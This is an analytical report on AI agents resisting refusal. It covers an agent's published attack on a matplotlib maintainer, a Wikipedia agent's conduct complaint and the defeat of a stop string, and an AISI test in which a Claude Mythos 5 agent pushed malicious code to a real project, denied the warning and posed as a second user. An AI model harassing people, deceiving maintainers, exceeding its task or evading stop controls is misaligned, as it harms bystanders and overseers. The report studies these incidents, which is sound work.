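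Experiments can show what agents are capable of writing. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents encountered a review bot that produced abusive comments. An agent running Google's Gemini model opened a public issue that called the comments "incredibly unprofessional" and asked for a change to the bot's configuration. In another case, a Gemini agent forwarded the bot's contemptuous words verbatim to a second agent in a routine request to tidy up some commits. These are single examples from a staged setting with a hostile bot, so they don't show how often agents respond badly to a maintainer's refusal.

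A study of how agents usually respond to refusal would have to start with refusals that demonstrably reached the agent. Otherwise, researchers would count agents that never saw the refusal as having accepted it. They would also need to establish who wrote each reply, then record whether it accepted the decision, raised one objection, repeated an old argument or attacked someone. They would do the same for people whose work the same projects had refused, since a rate for agents means little without a human baseline.

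Researchers would have to save agents' responses soon after they appeared, because maintainers can delete abusive comments and whole pull requests sometimes disappear. Raskin and colleagues lost seven pull requests before they could read them. Researchers would also have to look beyond the thread, because an agent can continue the dispute elsewhere. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer, for instance, was a blog post.

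### How many refusals would be enough?

If researchers did all this and found no hostile replies, how much they could conclude would depend on how many refusals they had read. If hostile replies follow a proportion p of refusals, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n refusals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

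The table applies this to samples of different sizes. The first three sizes match those of existing collections of refused pull requests, which nobody has checked for hostile replies.

| Refusals read, with no hostile reply found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 353 (Peralta and colleagues' sample) | about 1 in 120 |
| 562 (Ehsani and colleagues' accessible sample) | about 1 in 190 |
| 7,270 (all refusals in the curated part of AIDev) | about 1 in 2,400 |
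| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show that the rate of hostile replies is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would therefore have to read every reply to about 30,000 refusals and find none that were hostile. One hostile reply would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 6,300.

Such low rates matter because agents send so many pull requests. If projects refused a quarter of the 932,791 pull requests in the full AIDev release, and agents reacted with hostility to 1 in 10,000 refusals, there would still be about 23 hostile replies.

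The calculation also assumes that the coders recognise every hostile reply. With a classifier that caught only four out of five, they would need 37,500 refusals to support the same claim. Lack of independence between refusals is a bigger problem for self-running agents, because a hundred refusals of one operator's agent, all under the same instructions, provide much less evidence than a hundred refusals of agents with different operators.

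## What happened when an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer?

On 11 February 2026, an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib who had just closed the agent's pull request. The case is unusually well documented because the agent published a log of what it had done, Shambaugh investigated the incident in four blog posts, and the agent's operator later described the set-up. But the operator is anonymous and nobody has published the agent's internal logs, so it is still unclear whether anyone told the agent to attack Shambaugh.

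### A small speed-up

To draw a chart, matplotlib often has to combine a list of x coordinates and a list of y coordinates into a list of points. In some places it did this with the function column_stack, which alternates between the two lists as it writes them to memory. Another function, vstack, copies each list as a single block, and transposing the result then gives the list of points without moving any data. This is faster, but it can safely replace column_stack only when the lists have matching dimensions.

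Shambaugh had found this improvement himself. He described the solution, with timings, in issue 31130 and reserved it as a "good first issue" for newcomers. In *More Things Have Happened* (Shambaugh, 2026), he writes that preparing the issue took longer than changing the code would have. He thought it was worth the effort because a beginner could learn from the task with help from maintainers.

The agent submitted the change as pull request 31132. Its own account of the day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists edits to three files and a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. This matches the 36% reduction the agent claimed, but it applies to a single operation, not to drawing a whole chart. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

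Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib also had a general rule that a person who understands the change must be involved in any new code. The agent couldn't meet either condition by revising its work. A commenter on his post argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on its performance. However, the maintainers reached that judgement only in later discussion, and a technical reason might not have satisfied the agent either.

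### The post about Shambaugh

The agent responded by looking into Shambaugh's record. It used GitHub's command-line tool to fetch his profile and search for his contributions to matplotlib, and found at least seven merged pull requests that improved performance. It built its case on the comparison "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". This comparison left out that Shambaugh had also found the second speedup and had deliberately left it for a beginner.

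In the resulting post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", the agent turned from Shambaugh's record to his motives. It claimed that the pull request had threatened him and made him wonder what he was worth if a machine could optimise code. "It's insecurity, plain and simple," the agent wrote. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the subject of Willison's note of the same name, Shambaugh adds that the agent presented invented details as fact. The agent also searched the wider web for his personal information and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this".

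The agent then commented on the closed pull request with a link to the post. Willison reproduces the comment, which ends "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The link was wrong at first, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. Asking matplotlib once to judge the code on its merits would have been a legitimate objection, but the agent attached that request to an attack on the maintainer's character.

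*Two Hours of War* appeared the same day. It reads like a project report, listing the commands the agent had used (one group is labeled "Research the target"), the obstacles it had met, and the lessons it had drawn, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

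### An apology, and more pull requests

Someone on the project's side replied that the agent could have found out why matplotlib wasn't accepting AI contributions. They also gave a reason specific to the library: matplotlib exists to communicate data visually, and its design depends on how people see, which is very different from how models process images. They conceded that much of the maintenance work doesn't affect what a chart looks like. The agent's speed-up presumably didn't either, so this argument is weaker here than the one about keeping the task for a newcomer.

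The agent published an apology but left the original post online. It kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. Willison wrote at the time that it wasn't clear whether the agent's owner was paying attention.

Shambaugh estimates, from impression rather than a count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full thread. This suggests that the post persuaded some readers. More fabrications followed when the technology site Ars Technica published, then withdrew, an article containing AI-generated quotes attributed to Shambaugh.

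The agent later discussed its own responsibility in a comment on a pull request to its website. It claimed that only after the attack was it given guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". It also said this guidance came from MJ, which is its own name. In *Forensics and More Fallout* (Shambaugh, 2026), Shambaugh calls the comment confused and advises against giving it much weight.

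### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. *The Operator Came Forward* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces much of their statement, which describes the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and gave the agent its own accounts, which kept their personal data out of its reach. They switched between several models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

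The operator told the agent to set up its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions on GitHub, looking for projects, writing and submitting code, and responding to issues. The operator also told it to run a website and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could follow its progress there instead of through messages.

These regular checks made the agent very likely to see a maintainer's comment, and it could publish whatever it wrote next. The operator had chosen a public blog for progress reports, so the agent's complaints went straight onto the open web and named the maintainer.

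The operator says they mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually told it to respond on its own, with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator thought that, at worst, maintainers would have to close a pull request and block the account.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. One line of their statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", because the line sits between two denials. The operator says that after the agent reported the negative reaction to its post, they told it "you should act more professional" and nothing else. The agent's later comment quotes two other instructions. The operator may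 have sent those at another time, or the model may have paraphrased or invented them, and it's impossible to tell which without a record of the messages.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and it then became inactive on GitHub.

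### What was in the personality file

An OpenClaw agent has a personality file, SOUL.md, which describes who it is and how it should behave. The operator published this agent's file, and much of it resembles the version that comes with OpenClaw.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
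| Opinions | "have opinions" | "Have strong opinions." |
| Initiative | "be resourceful before asking" | "Be resourceful." |
| Changes to the file | "This file is yours to evolve." | "This file is yours to evolve." |

The instruction most relevant to rejection is "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!", followed by one not to let people or other AIs bully or intimidate the agent. An agent with these instructions could easily treat a closed pull request as a dispute about who is right. Shambaugh's decision was about who the task was for, so it would stand even if the agent was entirely right about the speed-up.

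Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file reads "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The first sentence should have ruled out the attack, but it works only if the model classes its own conduct as being an asshole. The agent's posts described the attack as resistance to discrimination, and a model that has framed the situation that way may not apply the rule to itself.

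Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It is a page of plain English, some of it sensible advice to read the documentation and check the context before asking for help. It has none of the elaborate role-play or strings of odd characters often found in jailbreaks, the prompts people usually need to get around a model's safety training and make it misbehave.

He also thinks it is easy to see how the file led to the attack. He may be right, but the attack is easier to explain afterwards than it would have been to predict. The file also includes an instruction to use only one sentence where one is enough, yet the agent wrote 1,100 words about a closed pull request. It then apologised, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent evidently didn't follow every line, so finding a combative line in the file doesn't prove that it caused the attack.

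### Did someone tell the agent to attack?

Shambaugh considers three explanations. He gives 75% odds that the agent acted autonomously, meaning the operator didn't order, review or approve the post. He puts the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a person was posing as an AI at 5%. These are personal estimates by the target of the attack. The AI Incident Database is more guarded and includes "Allegedly" in the incident's title on its *matplotlib* page.

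The best evidence against a human impostor is the account's activity on GitHub. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract it, and Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The "two hours" in the agent's title are counted from when it submitted the pull request, not from the start of this activity. The agent had also researched and written two long posts faster than a person could have by hand, in a style typical of AI text.

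There was some reason to suspect that a person was posing as the agent. Nobody had documented an attack like this before, and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which estimated that 54% of the activity there came from people pretending to be bots. But writing a few posts as a pretend bot is much easier than keeping up a coding account around the clock for two and a half days, so 5% seems reasonable.

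The activity record is far less useful for determining whether the agent acted on its own or was told what to do. It shows that software was operating the account, but the operator could have messaged that software at any point in the 59 hours. The AI style of the posts has the same limitation, since a model would have written much the same text whether or not it was following a one-line order.

Shambaugh has to rely mostly on the operator's word and on guesses about motive to separate these two explanations. The operator denies giving the order. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to troll maintainers. The post stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the blog. Nobody had much reason, either, to expect a quarrel over a minor speed-up to attract so much attention.

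But the operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole account, including the personality file. They may have wanted attention for an apparently autonomous agent. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News, which would have given its creator a financial motive. Shambaugh suspects it was launched by opportunists with no connection to the agent.

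Some of the evidence could support either explanation. Shambaugh counts the operator's decision to eventually come forward as evidence that the agent acted on its own, and the six days they waited as evidence that they directed it. He also notes that the operator and the agent published matching copies of the personality file. The agent's copy lacked the last few lines, but a more serious problem is that the copies aren't independent, because the operator could post to the agent's blog. Without the operator's testimony, the first two explanations would be much closer in probability than 75% to 20%.

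Sceptics have proposed more specific versions of the second explanation. A commenter named Évelyne thought the attack differed too sharply in tone and concerns from the agent's earlier posts. From her own experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus, she doubted that a model could sustain such a performance without someone steering it. She suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took it personally when their character was refused. This is possible, but the change of tone is weak evidence, because a model's tone is likely to change somewhat when it goes from writing about code to writing about a rejection.

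Another commenter, "ag", objected to Shambaugh's remark that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks through their websites. The commenter pointed out that instead of asking for a hit piece, an operator could ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, and a model might well comply. This is a good reason not to treat a model's usual refusals as evidence about who gave the order, but it doesn't show that this operator gave such an instruction.

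Whether the operator ordered the post matters a great deal for understanding how agents respond to refusal. If the operator did, the case is mainly about a person who responded badly to a refusal and had a powerful tool for doing so. For the person attacked, the question matters less than people think, as Shambaugh argues, because targeted harassment has become easy and hard to trace in either case.

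### Who wrote the combative lines?

Even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator may have made it likely by writing a combative personality file, or the agent may have made the file combative through its own edits. Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers both possibilities, and he doesn't give separate odds for them. His best guess is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent added and changed others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely.

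The default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and many lines in this agent's file read like AI writing. The operator says they don't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. They connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assume its instructions gradually changed there. If so, the agent could have become more aggressive through reading other bots' posts, with each edit to its file influencing the next.

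But the text of the file suggests that a person wrote at least two parts of it. One is "Your a scientific programming God!" The other is the instruction to support the "USA 1st ammendment", in the free-speech line that the operator couldn't explain. Language models rarely make spelling mistakes like these unless they are copying or imitating someone. The agent could have copied the free-speech line from elsewhere, but the operator seems more likely to have written it, and has an obvious interest in playing down their part.

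SOUL.md also included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any changes to the file. Either the agent did so and the operator let the drift continue, or it didn't and nobody noticed that the safeguard had failed. An edit history would show which lines came first, and Shambaugh asked to see one before the operator came forward. The agent's own account doesn't help, because it wrote of the file in a later post, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

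The difference affects what could have prevented the attack. If the operator wrote a belligerent file, writing a milder one could have been enough. If the agent rewrote a harmless file, good initial instructions wouldn't have been enough, and the operator would have had to prevent or review the agent's edits.

### Looking for the cause

If the published file is genuine and complete, this case shows that an agent can attack a maintainer without a jailbreak or any instruction to do harm. One case isn't enough to identify the cause, and the operator's practice of switching models makes this harder. Nobody has established which model wrote the attack, or whether the same model did the research and wrote both the post and the apology. The case therefore can't support a claim that one company's model responds worse to rejection than another's.

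It is equally hard to attribute the attack to one line of the file. Besides "Don't stand down", possible causes include the "God" line, the reference to free speech and the operator's habit of telling the agent not to ask. Earlier blog posts or material from Moltbook may also have contributed. To find out, researchers would have to run the same set-up many times with the same refusal, removing one element at a time, and compare how often the agent attacked, then repeat this with several models. Even then, they might not reproduce the original conditions, because the agent's memory at the time is unavailable.

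We also can't tell from this case how often agents attack people. Shambaugh knew of no earlier example, but he estimated that OpenClaw and similar software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and nobody was counting how often their agents were rejected. MJ Rathbun apparently made only one such attack while sending code to many projects, but nobody has published how many of those projects rejected it. The attack became widely known partly because Shambaugh recognised what had happened and spent hours that day writing a reply. Few people might have heard about it if the agent had attacked a maintainer who had no blog or no time to investigate.

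## In what other cases have agents fought a refusal?

At least two other agents resisted rejection in public in 2026. In March, after Wikipedia's editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist, it filed a conduct complaint against one of them and blogged about the experience. In July, during a British government test, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When a bystander raised the alarm, the agent denied the charge and used a second identity to vouch for itself.

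### An agent on Wikipedia

The fullest description of the first case is *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. The agent began editing in the first week of March, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. The agent soon confirmed that it was built with Claude and ran on OpenClaw, the same software as the matplotlib agent. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources.

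This candour didn't make the edits acceptable, because Wikipedia already prohibited people from generating new articles with AI. One editor posted a string of characters designed to stop Claude-based systems by triggering their safety features, and the agent went quiet. Another editor then blocked the account, which had been running bot scripts without approval.

For the next few days, the agent appeared to have accepted the decision. The editor who had blocked it then asked what it had been meant to do, posting the question on its talk page, a discussion page that blocked accounts can usually still edit. The agent answered at length a day later and named the person it said was its operator. An editor posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. That editor later found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the agent's software between the two attempts.

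The agent responded to the second attempt by adding a "Conduct concerns" section to its talk page, citing three of Wikipedia's policies. It argued that the editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot, and that the stop string was harassment because it interfered with the agent's participation in the discussion. It also claimed that asking who operated it was an attack on a private individual, although it had volunteered a name itself. Because it was blocked, it could not file a formal complaint on the noticeboard for such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one for it. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page.

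An agent can accept a refusal gracefully and still remark once, calmly, that an editor was rude to it. In this complaint, the agent went further and asked volunteers to pursue a case that the block prevented it from pursuing itself. The complaint was still much milder than the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, because it was about what the editor had done and didn't speculate about his character or make up a motive.

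The agent accepted the block but objected to the questioning that followed. "I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair," it wrote on its blog on 12 March, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). It wrote that whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia was "a question about agency" and not about policy. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's complaint that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its own topics. The editors asked because they needed to know who was responsible for the account.

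The blog wasn't a reliable record of the dispute. The Wikipedian notes that it left out the conduct complaint. The agent also wrote that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but by The Wikipedian's dates it was less than a week. The agent repeated its grievance about the stop string on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

### What the operator did

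The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial AI company Covexent. He told 404 Media that he had thought important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience.

Gizmodo concludes from this that the agent was acting like a person because its owner told it to. That may be true of the blog posts, but Jacobs's remark is vague and doesn't clearly cover the complaint on the talk page. The complaint is therefore somewhat better evidence of what an agent may write without a specific request, though only the agent's logs could show whether anyone requested it.

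The change to the software is more significant. If the editor read the code records correctly, the operator altered the agent during the dispute, and a stop signal that had worked before no longer worked afterwards. The matplotlib agent's operator, by contrast, admits only to having paid too little attention.

Some Wikipedia editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. One replied that it made no practical difference, because they would have to deal with a person pretending to be an agent in the same way. That is sensible for an editor, but a researcher studying how agents behave still needs to know whether TomWikiAssist was one.

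### Is Wikipedia a fair comparison?

Wikipedia and open-source projects both take contributions from strangers, keep a public history of changes and leave decisions to their contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, told Gizmodo that volunteer editors set the site's editorial policies through discussion and consensus. Like the matplotlib maintainer, the editors who dealt with TomWikiAssist were volunteers who enforced a community's rules and had to handle an agent's reaction themselves.

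A pull request waits for a maintainer to merge it, whereas an edit to Wikipedia usually appears at once and volunteers clean up afterwards. Wikipedia also has unusually many written rules on conduct, and the agent modelled its complaint on them. An agent with the same grievance on GitHub might have had no policies to cite and complained on its blog straight away.

The reasons for refusal also differed. Matplotlib had reserved the task for people, whereas TomWikiAssist had skipped a Wikipedia approval process that its operator could have tried to complete. Wikipedia ruled out most such approvals on 20 March, when it adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article text, except to copyedit one's own writing or to translate.

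### A malicious pull request during a test

The July case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. To measure how well models can hack, it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

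The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that the totals of 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol are counts, not rates. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Comparing runs is more informative. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. These figures are still hard to interpret, because the two models may not have faced the same conditions and the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

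AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, the instructions also ruled out the intended solution by mistake. That mistake can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because some agents took them even with correct instructions.

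In the most serious run, the agent failed to solve the task by permitted means. It then wrongly concluded that it could reach the test network through software on GitHub, and opened a pull request containing malicious code on a project whose developers had no connection with the test. Unlike the agents at matplotlib and Wikipedia, this one was not trying to improve the project. It needed the maintainer's approval only to complete a different task.

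### How the agent answered the alarm

An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters report, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and the project as myNetwork.

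The agent denied the accusation, replying, "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It rewrote the pull request's history to remove the evidence. It then posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked the second. According to The Hacker News, the agent went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone caught it. AISI adds that the agent considered continuing under yet another identity.

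The maintainer closed the pull request anyway. The agent had kept up its effort for 34 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, which ended the run.

The agent disputed a correct criticism, pushed new versions that were still malicious, and posed as another user to support itself. Yet much of the thread looks like an ordinary review, and the reply about the warning is civil. A classifier that looked for hostile language would probably miss this thread and flag the matplotlib one, although the July agent was trying to do far more damage.

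The agent posted its denial of the accusation and its endorsement of itself while the pull request was still open, so it was not yet responding to a closure. The case can reasonably count as resistance to refusal because the agent was trying to prevent one, but it is weaker evidence of how agents respond to a maintainer's final decision.

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

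### Did the agent believe the maintainer was real?

In August AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. This matters because hacking exercises often include invented characters whom an agent may be allowed to deceive. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses, after sharing their findings with each other.

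In its reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas" and often concluded that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found many of the grounds for this conclusion poor. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, but a human who uses AI tools would have the same file. The team listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

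Errors that all point the same way are unlikely to be random. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes the model's approach to its task is safe and acceptable.

They then tested whether better information would have changed the agent's behaviour. They summarised the transcript from just before the agent submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They gave the model the edited summary and either asked it about the maintainer or let it continue the task with simulated tools.

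After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. In another test, the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model could therefore give the right answer about the maintainer without acting on it, so simple ignorance is an unconvincing explanation for the attacks.

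Information seems to have more effect if it arrives early. Bot Mutiny summarises experiments in which Anthropic replayed the incident from different points without real internet access:

| Starting point of the replay | Original transcript | Edited to indicate that real people were involved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Began the attack in 83% of replays | Began it in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Stopped by itself in 2% | Stopped in 5% |

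Anthropic suggests that "momentum" builds as an attack proceeds. If so, maintainers are likely to object too late, because they first hear of the plan when the pull request arrives.

All of these experiments were simulations, which may not match the original conditions. A model's answers and written reasoning are also imperfect evidence of what caused its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only cybersecurity challenges and know too little about Mythos 5's training to explain the pattern with confidence. Newer Claude models began the attack much less often in Anthropic's replays, but their outputs also showed more suspicion that they were being tested.

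AISI and Anthropic both treat the incident as a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also covers the other eight runs but concentrates on this one. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and had never before seen its models aim this kind of deception at real people. Anthropic treated the faulty instructions and the agent's early attempts to stay within the rules as mitigating factors. Each organisation had some responsibility, Anthropic for the model and AISI for the test, so an outside view would be useful. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review.

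### The cases compared

In one other case, a suspected agent gave up. On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind for making machine-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. The Wikipedian reports that it "simply shut down and was blocked". Nobody has established whether the model accepted the decision, its operator switched it off, or it had no way to respond. The case is a poor example of graceful acceptance because the account had ignored the earlier warnings.

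| Case (2026) | Agent's goal | Operator's role | Kind of refusal | Response | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib, February | Contribute code to scientific software | Gave little supervision; denies ordering the attack | Closure, because the task was reserved for people | Blog post attacking the maintainer, then an apology | Went inactive after the maintainer asked the operator to shut it down |
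| TomWikiAssist, March | Add missing material to Wikipedia | Apparently changed the software mid-dispute; "might have suggested" the posts | Block for running an unapproved bot | Conduct complaint, then posts on its blog and Moltbook | Loss of talk page access ended it on Wikipedia only |
| HermeneuticMind, March | Edit a range of articles | Unknown | Warnings and a block | Ignored the warnings, then stopped | The account shut down |
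| Mythos 5, July | Complete a hacking test | Set the task, opened the internet and switched off filters | Public warning, then closure | Denial, altered history and a second identity | Ran out of its text allowance |

### Do the cases share a cause?

These cases don't show that the choice of model is the cause. Claude ran both TomWikiAssist and the July agent, but nobody has established which model wrote the matplotlib attack, and a widely used model would turn up in several cases even if it behaved no worse than others. The software doesn't explain all the cases either, since OpenClaw ran the first two agents but the July agent ran in AISI's own research environment.

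Combative instructions may have contributed to the agent's behaviour at matplotlib, where its personality file included an instruction not to stand down. The July test shows no sign of a similar instruction. AISI states that nobody told the agent to deceive, and attributes the behaviour mainly to the persistent pursuit of a difficult goal.

Persistence explains the July case well but TomWikiAssist's behaviour poorly. That agent called its block fair, and complaining about an editor's manners would not have restored its right to edit. The matplotlib case lies somewhere in between. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic (2026) describes the agent's post about the maintainer as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent did ask matplotlib to judge its code on the merits, which fits that interpretation. However, it also wrote at length about prejudice and the rights of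 AI contributors, so it may not have been trying only to get its code approved.

All three agents that fought back could keep publishing after someone objected, apparently without anyone approving each message. An agent could hardly carry on a public fight without this freedom, but many autonomous agents have it and never start one. To find out why some agents fight, researchers would have to compare agents that stopped with agents that continued after the same refusal. The July test included 43 runs of Mythos 5 but can't provide this comparison, because in 34 of them the agent took no unsanctioned action and so had no outside maintainer to refuse it.

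The agents also used similar wording, each complaining of unfair treatment in the form of prejudice, harassment or an unjust warning. People often make the same complaints when a community turns them away, and models learn from text that people write, so the resemblance doesn't show that the same process produced all three responses.

### Which cases become known

These cases became known because somebody investigated them and published the results. The matplotlib maintainer had a blog, Wikipedia's editors discussed TomWikiAssist at length in public, and AISI had complete transcripts. HermeneuticMind, which left without a fight, got one short paragraph in an article about TomWikiAssist. An agent that answers a closed pull request with "Understood" gives journalists little to write about, so news coverage makes agents look more combative than they are.

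But the most deceptive agents may also escape notice. On GitHub, the July attack consisted of a malicious pull request and a second account that supported it, and a human attacker could have done the same. Without AISI's records, the maintainer would have had little reason to suspect that one AI agent controlled both accounts.

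## How do people take refusal, and what does hostility cost maintainers?

Most people don't argue when an open-source project rejects their code. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, read 1,545 emails about rejected patches (code changes sent by email) to the Linux kernel and found an argument in only 27 of the 262 threads. Rudeness was more common than argument, and most of it came from maintainers. Agents' behaviour should be judged against what people do in the same position, but the figures on people are harder to use than they look.

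### How often conversations turn toxic

The most careful large count of toxic conversations on GitHub is in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, which covers 124,757 issue and pull request discussions in 340 popular repositories from January 2024 to January 2025. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) counted a conversation as toxic if its language was rude, dismissive or hostile enough to make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. Harsh criticism of code didn't count if it stayed professional. They found 946 toxic conversations (0.76%).

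The team could not label that many conversations by hand, and language models are poor at spotting the indirect rudeness common among programmers. One large model the team tested missed half of the toxic conversations in an earlier, hand-labelled set. The team therefore used a small model to label each conversation and score it on eight features, such as escalation, dismissiveness and hostility towards a person. A second program used the scores to flag 1,874 labels as likely to be wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed those conversations and changed 169 labels, nearly all from non-toxic to toxic. They also checked 5,000 of the remaining conversations and found 11 errors. If the rest contain errors at the same rates, the true share is about 0.82%, so mislabelling makes little difference to the total.

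Toxicity was about five times as common in pull requests that projects did not accept (1.19% of 12,999) as in those they accepted (0.23% of 24,656). The comparison doesn't show who was toxic or when, so it doesn't measure how badly people take refusal. The contributor may have insulted the maintainer after the closure, the maintainer may have been rude while closing the pull request, or a quarrel may have led to the closure.

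Other studies give quite different rates. Raman and colleagues trained a classifier to find toxic discussions for *Stress and Burnout in Open Source* (2020). They estimated that about 0.6% of conversations were toxic and concluded that toxicity fell between 2012 and 2018. In *Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (2022), Miller, Cohen and colleagues consider that estimate too high because the classifier raises many false alarms. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu ran an automatic detector over 2,828 projects for *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) and found that profanity was the most common kind of toxicity. For *Predicting Developers’ Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked programmers at Google about particular reviews of their own code.

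| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Stress and Burnout in Open Source* | GitHub conversations, 2012–2018 | about 0.6% toxic |
| Rahman and colleagues | GitHub conversations, January 2024 to January 2025 | 0.76% toxic |
| Rahman and colleagues | Pull requests not accepted, same period | 1.19% toxic |
| Sarker and colleagues, as cited by Rahman and colleagues | Rejected pull requests | 3.26% with a toxic comment |
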